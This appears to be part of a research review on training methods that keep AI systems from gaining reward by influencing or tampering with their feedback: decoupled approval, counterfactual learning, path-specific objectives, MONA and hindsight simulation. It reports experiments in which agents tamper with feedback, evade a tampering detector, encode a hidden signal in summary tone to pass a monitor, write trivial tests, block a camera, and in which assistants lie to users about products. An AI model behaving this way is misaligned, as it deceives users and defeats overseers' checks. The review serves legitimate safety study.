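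The content of a warning seems to matter. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* found that telling readers AI had written a political message made no significant difference to how persuasive it was. But *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that people found a chatbot less persuasive when they thought it was politically biased. Making people suspicious of an AI's motives seems to help more than telling them they are dealing with an AI. Evaluators could, for example, be reminded that training has rewarded the model for winning their approval. Nobody has shown that such a reminder still works on someone who has read it daily for a year, and in the experiments about half of the persuasive effect remained even right after the warning.

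Most of the AI persuaders in these studies worked from written instructions, whereas evaluators face an assistant that gets many thousands of chances during training to learn what they approve of. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, such training made wrong answers more convincing. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues got modest gains from selecting replies for persuasiveness, but they used a single round of training on past conversations. Longer training that continued on new conversations might achieve more.

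Simulated evaluators may have the opposite problem and be too easy to persuade. OpenAI reported success rates of up to 57% in a test where one model tries to talk another into paying it. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tried the same scenario on people who had received no special preparation, and only 32.4% gave in. This adds to the doubts about the simulated users in the experiments by Williams and colleagues.

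The experiments could underestimate or overestimate how much AI persuades daily users. People in the voter experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) points out, and may have been more guarded than someone asking for help with a letter. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) found that spoken conversations with AI shifted opinions even when the researchers hadn't told the AI to persuade. But daily users can change the subject or close the window, and they can often check an answer themselves, for example by cooking a recipe and tasting the result. Other answers are harder to check. Someone who asks whether they were right to leave a job may never find out, and their next conversation about it will probably be with the same assistant.

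## Can feedback be separated from the action it judges?

Warnings can make people harder to persuade, but an assistant still scores higher if it influences them. Researchers have therefore looked for training methods in which influencing people no longer raises the score.

### How decoupled approval works

The most direct method is decoupled approval, which Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind developed in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020). They assume that a system can affect everything that carries feedback to it. A person gives true feedback, but the training algorithm receives a corrupted version. For example, the system might have pressed a button that adds points, or turned the person into someone who gives high ratings.

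The method uses *approval*, a person's judgment of how good an action would be, including its later consequences. Since the person has already taken the future into account, the system only has to pick the action with the highest approval now. Each training step works as follows:

1. The system draws an action to take, using its current probabilities for each possible action.
2. It makes a separate draw from the same probabilities to choose an action to ask about, called the query.
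3. It carries out the first action and asks the person about the query.
4. It receives feedback on the query, which the action it carried out may have distorted.
5. The algorithm uses that feedback to change the probability of the query, and leaves the action it carried out unscored.

In symbols, the update is

θ ← θ + α d ∇ log π(k),

where θ stands for the system's adjustable numbers, α is the step size, d is the feedback received, and π(k) is the probability of the query k. The last term is the direction of change that makes k more likely. Ordinary training with approval uses the same rule, except that the query is always the action just taken.

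Drawing the query and the action separately helps if the distortion adds the same amount, c, to feedback on every query. The system chose the query independently of the action that caused the distortion, so c carries no information about which query is better. Adding c raises the probability of whichever query was drawn and lowers the others, since probabilities must sum to one. On average these changes cancel exactly, but a large distortion can still make training noisier.

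#### A worked example

Suppose an assistant can either work or tamper with its feedback. People's approval is 1 for working and 0 for tampering, but tampering adds 5 to all feedback at that step. In ordinary training, working gets 1 and tampering gets 0 + 5 = 5, so the assistant learns to tamper.

Let p be the current probability that the assistant tampers. With separate draws, a query about working earns 1 + 5p on average, and a query about tampering earns 5p. The tampering adds 5p to both, so working averages 1 more than tampering whatever p is.

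Now suppose tampering adds 5 only to feedback about tampering. Feedback is 1 for queries about working and still 5p for queries about tampering, so training reinforces tampering whenever p is greater than 0.2. The table shows the average feedback when the assistant tampers half the time.

| Training method | Feedback on working | Feedback on tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 | 5 |
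| Separate draws, 5 added to all feedback | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Separate draws, 5 added only to feedback on tampering | 1 | 2.5 |

In the last case, the outcome depends on how often the assistant tampers at the start. An assistant that tampers 10% of the time gets an average of 0.5 for tampering and will tend to stop, while one that tampers 30% of the time gets 1.5 and will tend to do it more. The probability above which training reinforces tampering also falls as influence becomes more effective. If tampering added 50 instead of 5, it would be 2%.

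Uesato and colleagues call actions like this self-aggrandizing, and acknowledge that their proof doesn't cover them. They suspect the method would still work if such actions were rare enough, which fits the example, but they leave the question to future work. Some distortions would defeat any method, such as tampering that replaces all feedback with the same number and so leaves nothing to learn from.

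### A test in a simulated 3D world

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in REALab, a simulated 3D environment that represents feedback with physical objects. An agent moves around a room collecting small apples worth 1 point each. It can also stand on a sensor to open a door to a large apple worth 10, which ends the episode. The distance between two blocks in the room represents the agent's feedback, and the agent can push or throw the blocks. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the feedback the agent received ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10 points.

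| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
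| Feedback the agent could not corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

An agent that could not influence its feedback still disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes, although it gained nothing by doing so. Decoupled approval with policy gradients, the update rule described above, led to tampering no more often than that. The Q-learning version needs an extra correction for how often the agent asks for feedback on each action. Without this correction, the tampering rate rose from 12% to 19%.

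Much of the improvement came before decoupling, from using approval and looking only one step ahead. Agents trained this way collected apples until they happened to come across a block, then threw it. They tampered when they had the chance but didn't seek out opportunities. Decoupling removed much of this opportunistic tampering.

Removing the incentive to tamper can work better than punishing tampering, because an agent can learn to evade detection. In tests, the detector caught all tampering by an agent that had not trained against it. But an agent trained with a penalty for detected tampering learned to move each block a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. Similarly, when Williams and colleagues used a filter to stop false booking confirmations, the assistant learned to talk users out of the trip.

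The test leaves out the hardest part, which is getting good approval from people. Instead, a neural network that had learned the task from the true rewards supplied the approval over roughly 100 million steps. Human evaluators would cost far more and make more mistakes. They would also have to imagine the results of an action the system didn't take. No company appears to have reported using decoupled approval in a deployed system.

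### Why reading a proposed answer can be enough

Developers can ask a person whether a robot should throw a block without having the robot throw it. But to ask about an assistant's answer, they normally have to show the person that answer, and reading it can persuade the person. A flattering answer flatters whoever evaluates it, even if the assistant sends the user a different one.

This is worse than the self-aggrandizing case in the example, where a query about tampering gained 5 points only when the assistant had also happened to tamper. If reading the query itself distorts the feedback, the query gains 5 points every time. Tampering then earns 5 points and working earns 1 at any value of p, exactly as in ordinary training.

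Ordinary RLHF already partly separates raters from the consequences of an answer, since paid raters often judge answers that nobody has acted on. Carroll and colleagues point out that RLHF can still train a model to win raters' approval by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the model's arguments misled evaluators who had no previous relationship with it.

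One way to separate feedback from the action it judges is to show evaluators a neutral description of the answer instead of the answer itself. An evaluator who reads "tells the user that a failed booking succeeded" can reject the answer without being fooled by it. This works when someone can check the relevant fact and write it down. It works less well for a long argument about a medical treatment, because the description would have to say whether the argument is misleading, which is what the evaluator is supposed to work out. If another model writes the description, evaluators depend on that model's honesty.

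Decoupling can still help with influence that doesn't come from the text under review. Suppose months of friendly conversation have made a user rate everything an assistant writes 10 points higher. If the assistant gets that bonus whichever answer the user judges, the bonus cancels out, and training doesn't reward the assistant for building the attachment. But if the attachment makes the user prefer warm answers, the bonus rewards the same kind of behaviour that produced the attachment. Some people who campaigned to keep GPT-4o praised its style as well as their relationship with it, so both effects seem plausible.

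### Using the preferences people would have had

Counterfactual designs score a system by the preferences a person would have had without it. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, explain the idea with instructions in an envelope. If developers tell an agent to pursue the goal that somebody put in the envelope an hour ago, the agent can't change that goal. If they tell it to pursue whatever goal the envelope contains in an hour, it can put an easy one in the envelope itself. They could instead tell it to pursue the goal the envelope *would* have contained in an hour if they had never switched the agent on. The agent could still write its own note, but that wouldn't change the goal it has to pursue.

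Everitt and colleagues describe a version of this in their work on reward tampering. Designers choose a fixed, safe way of behaving that should have little influence on the user. The system predicts what the user would have asked for if it had behaved that way, and pursues that. Under the method's assumptions, the system's only remaining reason to affect the user's instructions is to learn more about what the user would have wanted. That is usually welcome, though a system could take it too far, for example by interrogating the user.

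Nobody observes the alternative history, so the system has to learn how people form their wishes and turn them into instructions, and that process must work the same way in the real history and the alternative one. A platform could get some of the data by showing a random group of users an unpersonalized feed. A comparison group would be harder to find for an assistant that almost everyone already uses, or whose influence spreads through friends and the news.

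A counterfactual design can also lead a system to ignore a legitimate correction. Everitt and colleagues note that the system may disregard an instruction that the user would not have given if the system had behaved safely. Suppose an assistant starts deleting emails it considers unimportant, and its user tells it to stop. If the safe behaviour was to do nothing, that behaviour would have given the user no reason to complain, so the assistant might treat the complaint as irrelevant. Continual correction relies on such complaints because many faults become visible only after a system has acted.

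As a remedy, they suggest designing the system so that it has no reason to resist changes to how it learns its goals. If the counterfactual method caused trouble, the user could then switch the system to following current instructions. That would restore the user's control, but it would also bring back much of the exposure to influence that the counterfactual method was meant to remove.

Ashton and Franklin's objection to penalties on preference shifts applies here too, because these designs also discourage changes that people want. Counterfactual feedback appears to be untested in deployed assistants.

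### Unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong and colleagues also ask what it would mean, mathematically, for a system to learn what people want without being able to influence the answer. Their example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer. A child who has learned to value banking gets 10 points for becoming a banker, while one who has learned to value medicine gets 1 point for becoming a doctor. A child trying to score highly would therefore rather learn to value banking.

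A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the correct goal depends only on facts about the world, and experience matters only as evidence about those facts. Formally, there must be fixed probabilities P(R | w) of each goal R in each possible world w, such that after any complete history h of actions and observations,

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | w) P(w | h),

where the sum runs over all possible worlds. The system's actions can change how much it finds out, but they can't change the goal in any given world.

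A process is *unriggable* if, from any point onwards, the system's actions don't change the average goal it expects to end up with. This condition is weaker, but it still prevents the system from pushing its learning towards an easier goal on average. Whether the child's learning meets either condition depends on what the parents might say.

| Possible answers | Kind of learning | Reason |
|---|---|---|
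| The parents always agree, with banker and doctor equally likely | Uninfluenceable | Asking either parent reveals the same fact |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | Unriggable but influenceable | Either parent offers a 50% chance of "banker", but if they disagree, the choice of parent decides the career |
| The mother says "banker" and the father says "doctor" | Riggable | The child picks a career by picking a parent |

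Unriggable learning can still go badly wrong. In another of their examples, a coin flip decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent should get a point if its side wins. Before the flip, the agent can choose to swap the goals, so that it gets the point if its opponent wins. Either way, it has a 50% chance of wanting white to win, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will always swap, because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning.

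The main theorem is that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable and that, if the set of possible worlds is large enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart that gives the same average goal after every history. Both processes therefore lead to the same best behaviour.

The equivalent process may not have sensible goals. When all four combinations of answers are equally likely, Armstrong and colleagues construct one that values banking at 1.5 times its normal worth and medicine at −0.5 times in the world where both parents say "banker". The averages are correct, but neither parent meant that. In the chess example, the theorem implies that an uninfluenceable process could also produce an agent that loses on purpose. Developers therefore have to choose the right facts for the goal to depend on, as well as put those facts beyond the system's influence.

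Riggable learning can lead to choices that are worse by every goal the system might adopt. Suppose the mother would say "banker", the father would say "doctor", and the child loses 1 point by asking the mother. If the child follows the parent's answer, becoming a banker earns 10 points and becoming a doctor earns 1. The child therefore asks the mother, giving up a point to get the easier goal, and ends with 9 points instead of 1. Yet asking the father and becoming a banker anyway would have scored one point higher by both the banker's standard and the doctor's.

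#### Robots that avoid asking

The team turned the example into a small simulation. A robot could collect money, worth 10 points to a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 point to a doctor, and it lost 0.1 points for each move. A standard robot took its goal from the first parent it asked, and gave both goals equal weight if it asked neither. A counterfactual robot used the goal the mother would have given if it had gone straight to her. The researchers treated the mother's answer as correct.

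| Parents' answers | Standard robot, by its own reckoning | Standard robot, by the correct goal | Counterfactual robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both say "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Mother says "banker", father says "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Always agree, either answer equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the standard robot never asked anyone, because asking would have committed it to the doctor's goal. It went directly to the money and counted half of its value. In the second case, it walked to the mother to ask a question whose answer was already certain. When all four combinations were possible, it asked the father because he was closer, and so it pursued the wrong goal whenever the parents disagreed.

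The first case has a parallel in assistants. A system that takes its goal from what users tell it may do better by not asking questions whose answers would make its task harder, such as whether a user wants their essay corrected or only praised. Ratings would not show that it had failed to ask.

The counterfactual robot had an advantage in the simulation that real systems lack, because the researchers had specified what the parents could say and whose answer counted. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Developers would have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". Repeatedly retraining a deployed assistant on new feedback modifies the process while it runs, so developers would find it hard to have both the full guarantee against rigging and the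 freedom to keep fixing mistakes. Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for compromises that are almost unriggable but easier to change.

### Removing one route to a higher score

*Path-specific objectives* let a system raise its score by influencing some things but not others. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call a part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to write a good score for and easy to manipulate. People's political beliefs are an example. Designers mark the delicate part, then score each action as if that part had developed as it would have after a default action. In a causal influence diagram, this removes the paths that run from the system's decision through the delicate part to the score.

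In the simplest example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point. A short path would earn 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short path. If the designers mark the person's position as delicate, they score the short path as though the person were still standing there. The agent then gains nothing by pushing, so it takes the long path.

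If the person ends up in the river for some other reason, the agent will use the short path. It can respond to changes in the delicate part of the world, but it has no incentive to cause them. Similarly, a recommender could adapt as a user's interests change without gaining from influencing them.

Decoupled approval, the counterfactual designs, and the frozen model of a user's original preferences (described in the section on when training rewards influence) are all special cases of this method. They differ mainly in what they mark as delicate and which default they use.

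The researchers tried path-specific objectives in the news simulation by Krueger and colleagues, in which seeing articles on a topic always makes users more interested in it. They marked users' interests as delicate but still let the recommender build users' loyalty. Interests drifted less than under ordinary training, accuracy was about the same, and training took less than 15% longer. The results were similar whether the default was users' initial interests, a simple rule for how interests develop, or the interests they would have developed with random recommendations.

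But interests still drifted, and did so somewhat even when the recommender chose articles at random. Removing an incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate part is also *stable*, meaning that side effects are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to a puzzle box that opens easily under the right pressure but stays shut through any amount of random fumbling. They think political beliefs might be fairly stable, since people already face influences from many directions, but they note that this could fail if the content a user finds most interesting also happens to radicalize them.

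The opinion shift that researchers found on X may have been this kind of side effect. If so, a path-specific objective could leave it in place.

The method also requires a causal diagram, some way to observe psychological states such as beliefs, and a moral judgment about which of those states are delicate. When the system takes more than one step, even randomized experiments generally can't measure the required score, because nobody can observe how a person would react to a post if earlier posts had not changed their opinions. Farquhar and colleagues therefore rely on simulation. They report no use on a real platform, where a simulator would have to predict how millions of people's beliefs change.

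### Limiting how far ahead training looks

A system that works on a task over many steps can use an early step to make favorable feedback easier to get later. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this because it gives the early step credit for the rewards that follow. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), a method that withholds this credit.

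Each step gets a score of

immediate reward + approval,

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be for the rest of the task. The overseer looks ahead, so the system can learn to plan, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer. Setting a trap for a later evaluation earns nothing unless the overseer can see the step and likes it. The overseer doesn't have to recognize it as a trap.

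The team compared this method with ordinary training in three settings, using the same feedback for both. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. It earned a reward for writing correct tests, but not for making them thorough. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivially easy tests that poor code could pass. With MONA, it got a lower measured score but wrote better code, according to a separate set of thorough tests.

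In the second setting, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary whether to approve the loan. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the summary. A Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113 a year got a favourable description, while an otherwise identical English teacher got a sceptical one. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality almost never flagged a summary. The MONA model was about as accurate as possible without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality didn't affect its decisions.

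In one run, the team mistakenly rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but it still left nationality out and hid it in the tone. This suggests that the monitor did not teach the model to hide nationality. The team think the model already tended to avoid the subject. The comparison between the two training methods holds either way.

In the third setting, a simple grid, an agent earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole, and a camera ends the game once it sees a box go in. Ordinary training taught the agent to block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole, while MONA taught it to push in a single box as intended. Letting the agent optimize over more steps made blocking the camera more likely.

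#### Approval that depends on results

MONA's protection weakens if approval depends on what happens after a step. In the loan setting, the researchers based approval on how well a frozen copy of the model made the final decision. The model being trained soon learned to write summaries whose tone swayed the frozen copy, and nationality affected the decisions again. Freezing the copy stopped the model from coordinating with its own later training, but the copy could still be influenced by the hidden signal in the summaries.

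Farquhar and colleagues therefore want the overseer to base approval on whether a plan looks good, not on its results. But an overseer who judges plans in advance would reject brilliant ideas along with harmful ones. Farquhar and colleagues doubt, for example, that the method could have produced "Move 37" by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, because expert players at first thought the move was a mistake.

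Good approval may also be hard to automate. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced the perfect approval in the grid setting with small models trained to predict it. In the original data, the agent cheated in 91.5% of cases after ordinary training, while with MONA and perfect approval it never cheated and behaved as intended in 99.9% of cases. In the best run with learned approval, the agent also never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time.

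This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because an agent that usually fails has little chance to cheat. Heath makes the same point and notes that these runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work. Most set-ups had only one run. Longer training could make the agent more capable or bring the cheating back.

#### What remains for assistants

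MONA still leaves a system with an incentive to influence the overseer within a single step. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the method removes the incentive to control later rewards, but acknowledge that the system can still gain by making a person think its current action will turn out well. They say the method can't fix sycophancy, because an assistant can flatter a user in a single answer. MONA could discourage an assistant from spending ten conversations making a user dependent on it to get a better rating in the eleventh, provided that the overseer doesn't approve of the steps along the way.

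They also advised against using MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought the risks were too limited to justify the loss in performance. They recommended more monitoring instead, and expected MONA to become useful once people could no longer detect or repair important kinds of cheating.

Something like the short-sighted half of MONA is already common. Carroll and colleagues say that ordinary RLHF for language models resembles optimizing one step at a time, since it scores each answer when a rater sees it. That may be why the clearest failures in deployed assistants so far, such as GPT-4o's flattery, needed only one answer to take effect.

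## Does it help to ask people after they know the outcome?

Flattery and false reassurance can raise a single answer's rating because people usually rate the answer before they find out how its advice turns out. A simple response is to ask for *hindsight feedback*, a rating that someone gives after seeing real or simulated consequences of the advice.

### Foresight and hindsight value

Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, and a shop's assistant falsely says a cheap model has it. A suitable television would be worth 1 to the shopper, an unsuitable one −1, and buying nothing 0. The shopper is 90% sure the assistant is right, so buying the television seems to be worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8.

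*RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) calls this the *foresight value*, the value a person expects given what they believe after the conversation. The *hindsight value* is the expected value under a model of the world that doesn't rely on the conversation. If that model describes the television accurately, the hindsight value is −1.

If the shop has no suitable television, an honest assistant says so, and the shopper buys nothing and gets 0. The lie therefore rates 0.8 higher than honesty if ratings follow foresight value, and 1 lower if they follow hindsight value.

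### Simulating the outcome

Developers can't easily wait for every purchase to arrive, and it would be unethical to give people bad advice to see what happens. Liang and colleagues therefore simulate the consequences, in a method they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation:

1. The assistant talks with a user, who may be a person or another model.
2. The user decides what to do.
3. A world model, which can be another language model, predicts the outcome.
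4. An evaluator sees the outcome as well as the conversation, and only then gives feedback.
5. Developers train the assistant on that feedback in the usual way.

The prediction doesn't have to be perfect. If the world model is wrong about the television's resolution 20% of the time, buying it scores 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6 on average, which is worse than buying nothing. The assistant can't improve that score by sounding more convincing, because the conversation isn't an input to the world model. If it were, and the world model gave the assistant's claims as much weight as the shopper does, the lie would again score 0.8.

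However, training can still teach the assistant to exploit the world model's mistakes, even though the assistant can't cause them. If the world model were wrong about one television 60% of the time, buying it would score 0.2, and the assistant would gain by talking people into buying it, if necessary by lying. The assistant has no incentive to distort a prediction it can't influence, but that prediction must also be accurate enough that misleading the user doesn't raise the assistant's score.

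The simulation also has to look far enough ahead. Liang and colleagues prove that stopping after N steps changes the estimated difference in value between two ways of behaving by at most

γ^(N+1) (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ),

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step, and γ is the factor by which each later step counts for less. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the limit falls from 9 with no hindsight to about 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. It falls because the formula gives distant consequences little weight, so it offers less comfort about serious harm that takes years to appear.

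### Results with simulated customers

The team tested the method on assistants that advised people about shopping, restaurants and online courses. Each conversation was about three options, which differed in price and eight features. The assistant could see all the details, but the user had to ask for them.

A user who chose nothing got a utility of 0, and one who chose an option that failed their requirement got −1. For a suitable choice, utility was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. A user who paid $1,860 when the cheapest suitable television cost $1,438 would get 0.77.

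The assistants were two small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the users and evaluators. In the main tests, it also predicted the outcomes. The team collected 10,000 training comparisons for each setting and trained the assistants with two algorithms. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains the assistant against a reward model, while direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the comparisons directly. With "partial" hindsight, the evaluator received only some of the facts, such as whether the chosen product met the requirement.

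The table shows results for Llama-2-7B in the shopping setting, with ratings converted to a scale from −1 to 1.

| Training | Average rating | Average utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO, partial hindsight predicted by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

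With immediate feedback, satisfaction ratings rose during training while utility fell, and the assistant learned to claim that products had features they lacked. With hindsight feedback, ratings and utility rose together. The pattern was similar for restaurants and courses. Hindsight also helped when the assistant's own, weaker model predicted the outcomes, which supports the argument that the predictions don't have to be perfect.

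A utility of 0.18 is still modest, because a shopper who always bought nothing would score 0. But the honesty carried over to other tasks. After the Llama-3-8B assistant was trained only on shopping, its average accuracy on a set of tests for made-up information rose from 44% to 50% if the training used hindsight feedback, and fell to 43% if it used immediate feedback.

### Results with human participants

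Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online and gave each a shopping task with a set requirement. Half used an assistant trained on immediate feedback and half used one trained with partial hindsight. Participants asked about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the assistant from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement. Everyone rated the assistant again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

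| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants received almost identical first ratings, so a company that compared them only on those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better one. For the assistant trained on immediate feedback, people's first ratings did not correlate significantly with the utility they got.

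This is good evidence that hindsight works when the outcome is a simple fact that people learn quickly. The participants found out within minutes whether an imaginary purchase had a required feature. They hadn't chosen the requirement, and they didn't have to live with the product.

### Outcomes that people don't see

Even in the shopping setting, partial hindsight missed one kind of deception. A customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the assistant said the $950 model was the only one. The customer bought it and could confirm that the racks were adjustable, but couldn't learn from using it that they could have saved $180.

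People who buy nothing learn even less. In the study with human participants, those who bought nothing got no further information before their second rating, so an assistant that wrongly told them nothing was suitable could have avoided a lower rating. The booking assistant that Williams and colleagues studied could benefit in the same way when it talked travellers out of a trip. Evaluators can catch this only if they also know about the options the person passed up.

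Jones and colleagues point out that outside the laboratory, feedback from events is often slow, hard to interpret or absent. Financial or dietary advice may take years to show results. A job application might be rejected because of a bad cover letter or a strong field of candidates. Many personal and political questions never get a decisive answer. A simulator could supply an answer in these cases, but it would be hard to check whether that answer was right.

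Learning that advice was wrong also doesn't tell people why. In one experiment by Jones and colleagues, an assistant had been instructed to mislead students. Students who had seen that it was consistently wrong thought it was about as likely to have made mistakes as to have been instructed to mislead them. The cause matters little for training, since a low rating discourages both mistakes and deliberately misleading advice, but it matters to an auditor who has to decide what to repair.

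### When people approve in hindsight anyway

People who have acted on advice may defend it because they don't want to admit a mistake, or because they would have been pleased with almost any choice. Follow-up ratings can then be high even if the advice did nothing.

An experiment by Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), reported in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, shows how misleading such ratings could be. They randomly assigned 2,302 British adults to discuss either a personal problem or their hobbies with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Two to three weeks later, 76% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 60% of the hobby group.

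People who had followed the advice rated its value about 1 point higher on a five-point scale than those who had not. The difference was just as large in the hobby group, and people who had discussed a problem ended up with no better well-being than those who had discussed hobbies. Without this comparison, a developer who surveyed only people with problems might have concluded that the advice worked.

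Luettgau and colleagues caution that people who follow advice may already be more motivated to change, or may report improvement because they think the researchers expect it. The experiment doesn't show that people who followed advice were justifying their choices. But if following advice does raise later ratings by itself, training on those ratings would reward assistants for getting people to follow advice, even when the advice was bad. In an exploratory analysis, people followed advice more often when the model had flattered them more, so delayed ratings might still favour flattery.

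Waiting can by itself correct some ratings, because most political persuasion fades within months. Waiting doesn't help if the change in a person's beliefs or wants lasts longer. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave above-average ratings when they appeared to have adopted false beliefs, and a later survey would reach some of these users while they still held those beliefs.

A similar problem arises when an AI system changes what people want. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people shifted towards seeking advice from the sycophantic chatbot early on, and the shift lasted throughout, so a survey in the third week would have reached people whose preferences had already changed.

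The choice of question also matters. Kirk and colleagues found that warmer chatbots improved people's mood slightly more than colder ones during conversations, but this benefit shrank over repeated sessions. Asking about mood later would therefore show a smaller advantage for the warm chatbots, but they would still score higher if people were asked whether they wanted more AI companionship.

### What longer tests can reveal

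Platforms can also measure delayed effects by keeping a random *holdout group* on an older system for months. Tests before a launch typically last one or two weeks, while holdouts last 6 to 12 months, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024). The paper grew out of a workshop with staff from seven platforms.

Measuring later can reverse the result. Facebook removed some quality measures, including penalties for clickbait, from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month, they were seeing about 0.4% more posts than other users, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had risen above that of a holdout group by three months.

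Short tests mislead partly because different users leave at different rates. Suppose half of a platform's users are casual and have a 50% chance of staying each month, while the other half are loyal and have a 90% chance. A new algorithm raises the casual users' chance to 60% and lowers the loyal users' chance to 84%. After one month, it has kept 72% of users instead of 70%, so the test looks like a success. After six months, it has kept 20% instead of 27%. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) proves in a more general model that an A/B test can show better retention for a change that permanently lowers it.

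Holdouts remove the need to ask people to judge their own experience, but most measure activity. A platform that made people dependent on it could do well on that measure for years. Surveys about satisfaction or well-being are closer to what people value, but Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to ranking usually move these broad measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. Reliably detecting a difference of 0.01 standard deviations would take about 157,000 answers from each group. If only 2% of people responded, the platform would have to ask almost 8 million people in each group.

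Measures of regret are less common. In research on recommenders, "regret" usually means what the platform lost by recommending something other than the best item. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) instead defines it as what the user lost by following the recommendation, and notes that only a few studies do this. Regret is also hard to observe when people lose time rather than money, because viewers who wish they had spent an evening differently leave no record comparable to a product return.

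### Do companies train on delayed outcomes?

Several large platforms now train on survey answers, but they ask people almost immediately. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes asking viewers how well a video they have just seen matches their interests. In an A/B test with more than 10 million users, using the answers in ranking increased high survey ratings by 5.4% and total engagement by 5.2%.

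The Chinese video platform Kuaishou asks some viewers whether they are satisfied with a video once they have watched at least seven seconds or half of it. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Kuaishou researchers, reports that the question appears on about 0.5% of views and that fewer than 2% of those viewers respond, which works out to fewer than one answer per 10,000 views. These surveys may measure enjoyment better than clicks do, but they can't measure regret that viewers feel later.

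Pinterest wants its recommender to bring people back over the long term, but trains it on early signs that they will return. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, explain that data on returning users are sparse, arrive late and are hard to trace to any one recommendation. They studied people who had been visiting at most once a week and looked for behaviour that came before a lasting increase in use. Saving posts and exploring related ones in depth were good signs, while quick browsing was often misleading.

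Pinterest now rewards its recommender for such behaviour, and A/B tests showed gains in engagement and retention. But the model used to choose the signs, when given two users, would identify the one who became more active only 65–70% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The recommender could also learn to produce the early signs without the later benefit, which is the usual problem with a proxy.

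Developers can combine early and delayed signals. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes a method that predicts a reward from early evidence and updates the prediction as more arrives, since the full reward can take weeks to observe. In an A/B test on a service with hundreds of millions of users, the method did better than approaches that used only early signals or only the delayed reward.

For AI assistants, the clearest examples come from programming. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that a new model for its coding assistant produced 20% more text that programmers accepted and kept. Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer* describes a coding model that the company improves with data from live use. In A/B tests, its edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in users' code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Whether users keep code is a better measure than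 whether they liked it at first, although they also keep code with bugs that nobody has noticed.

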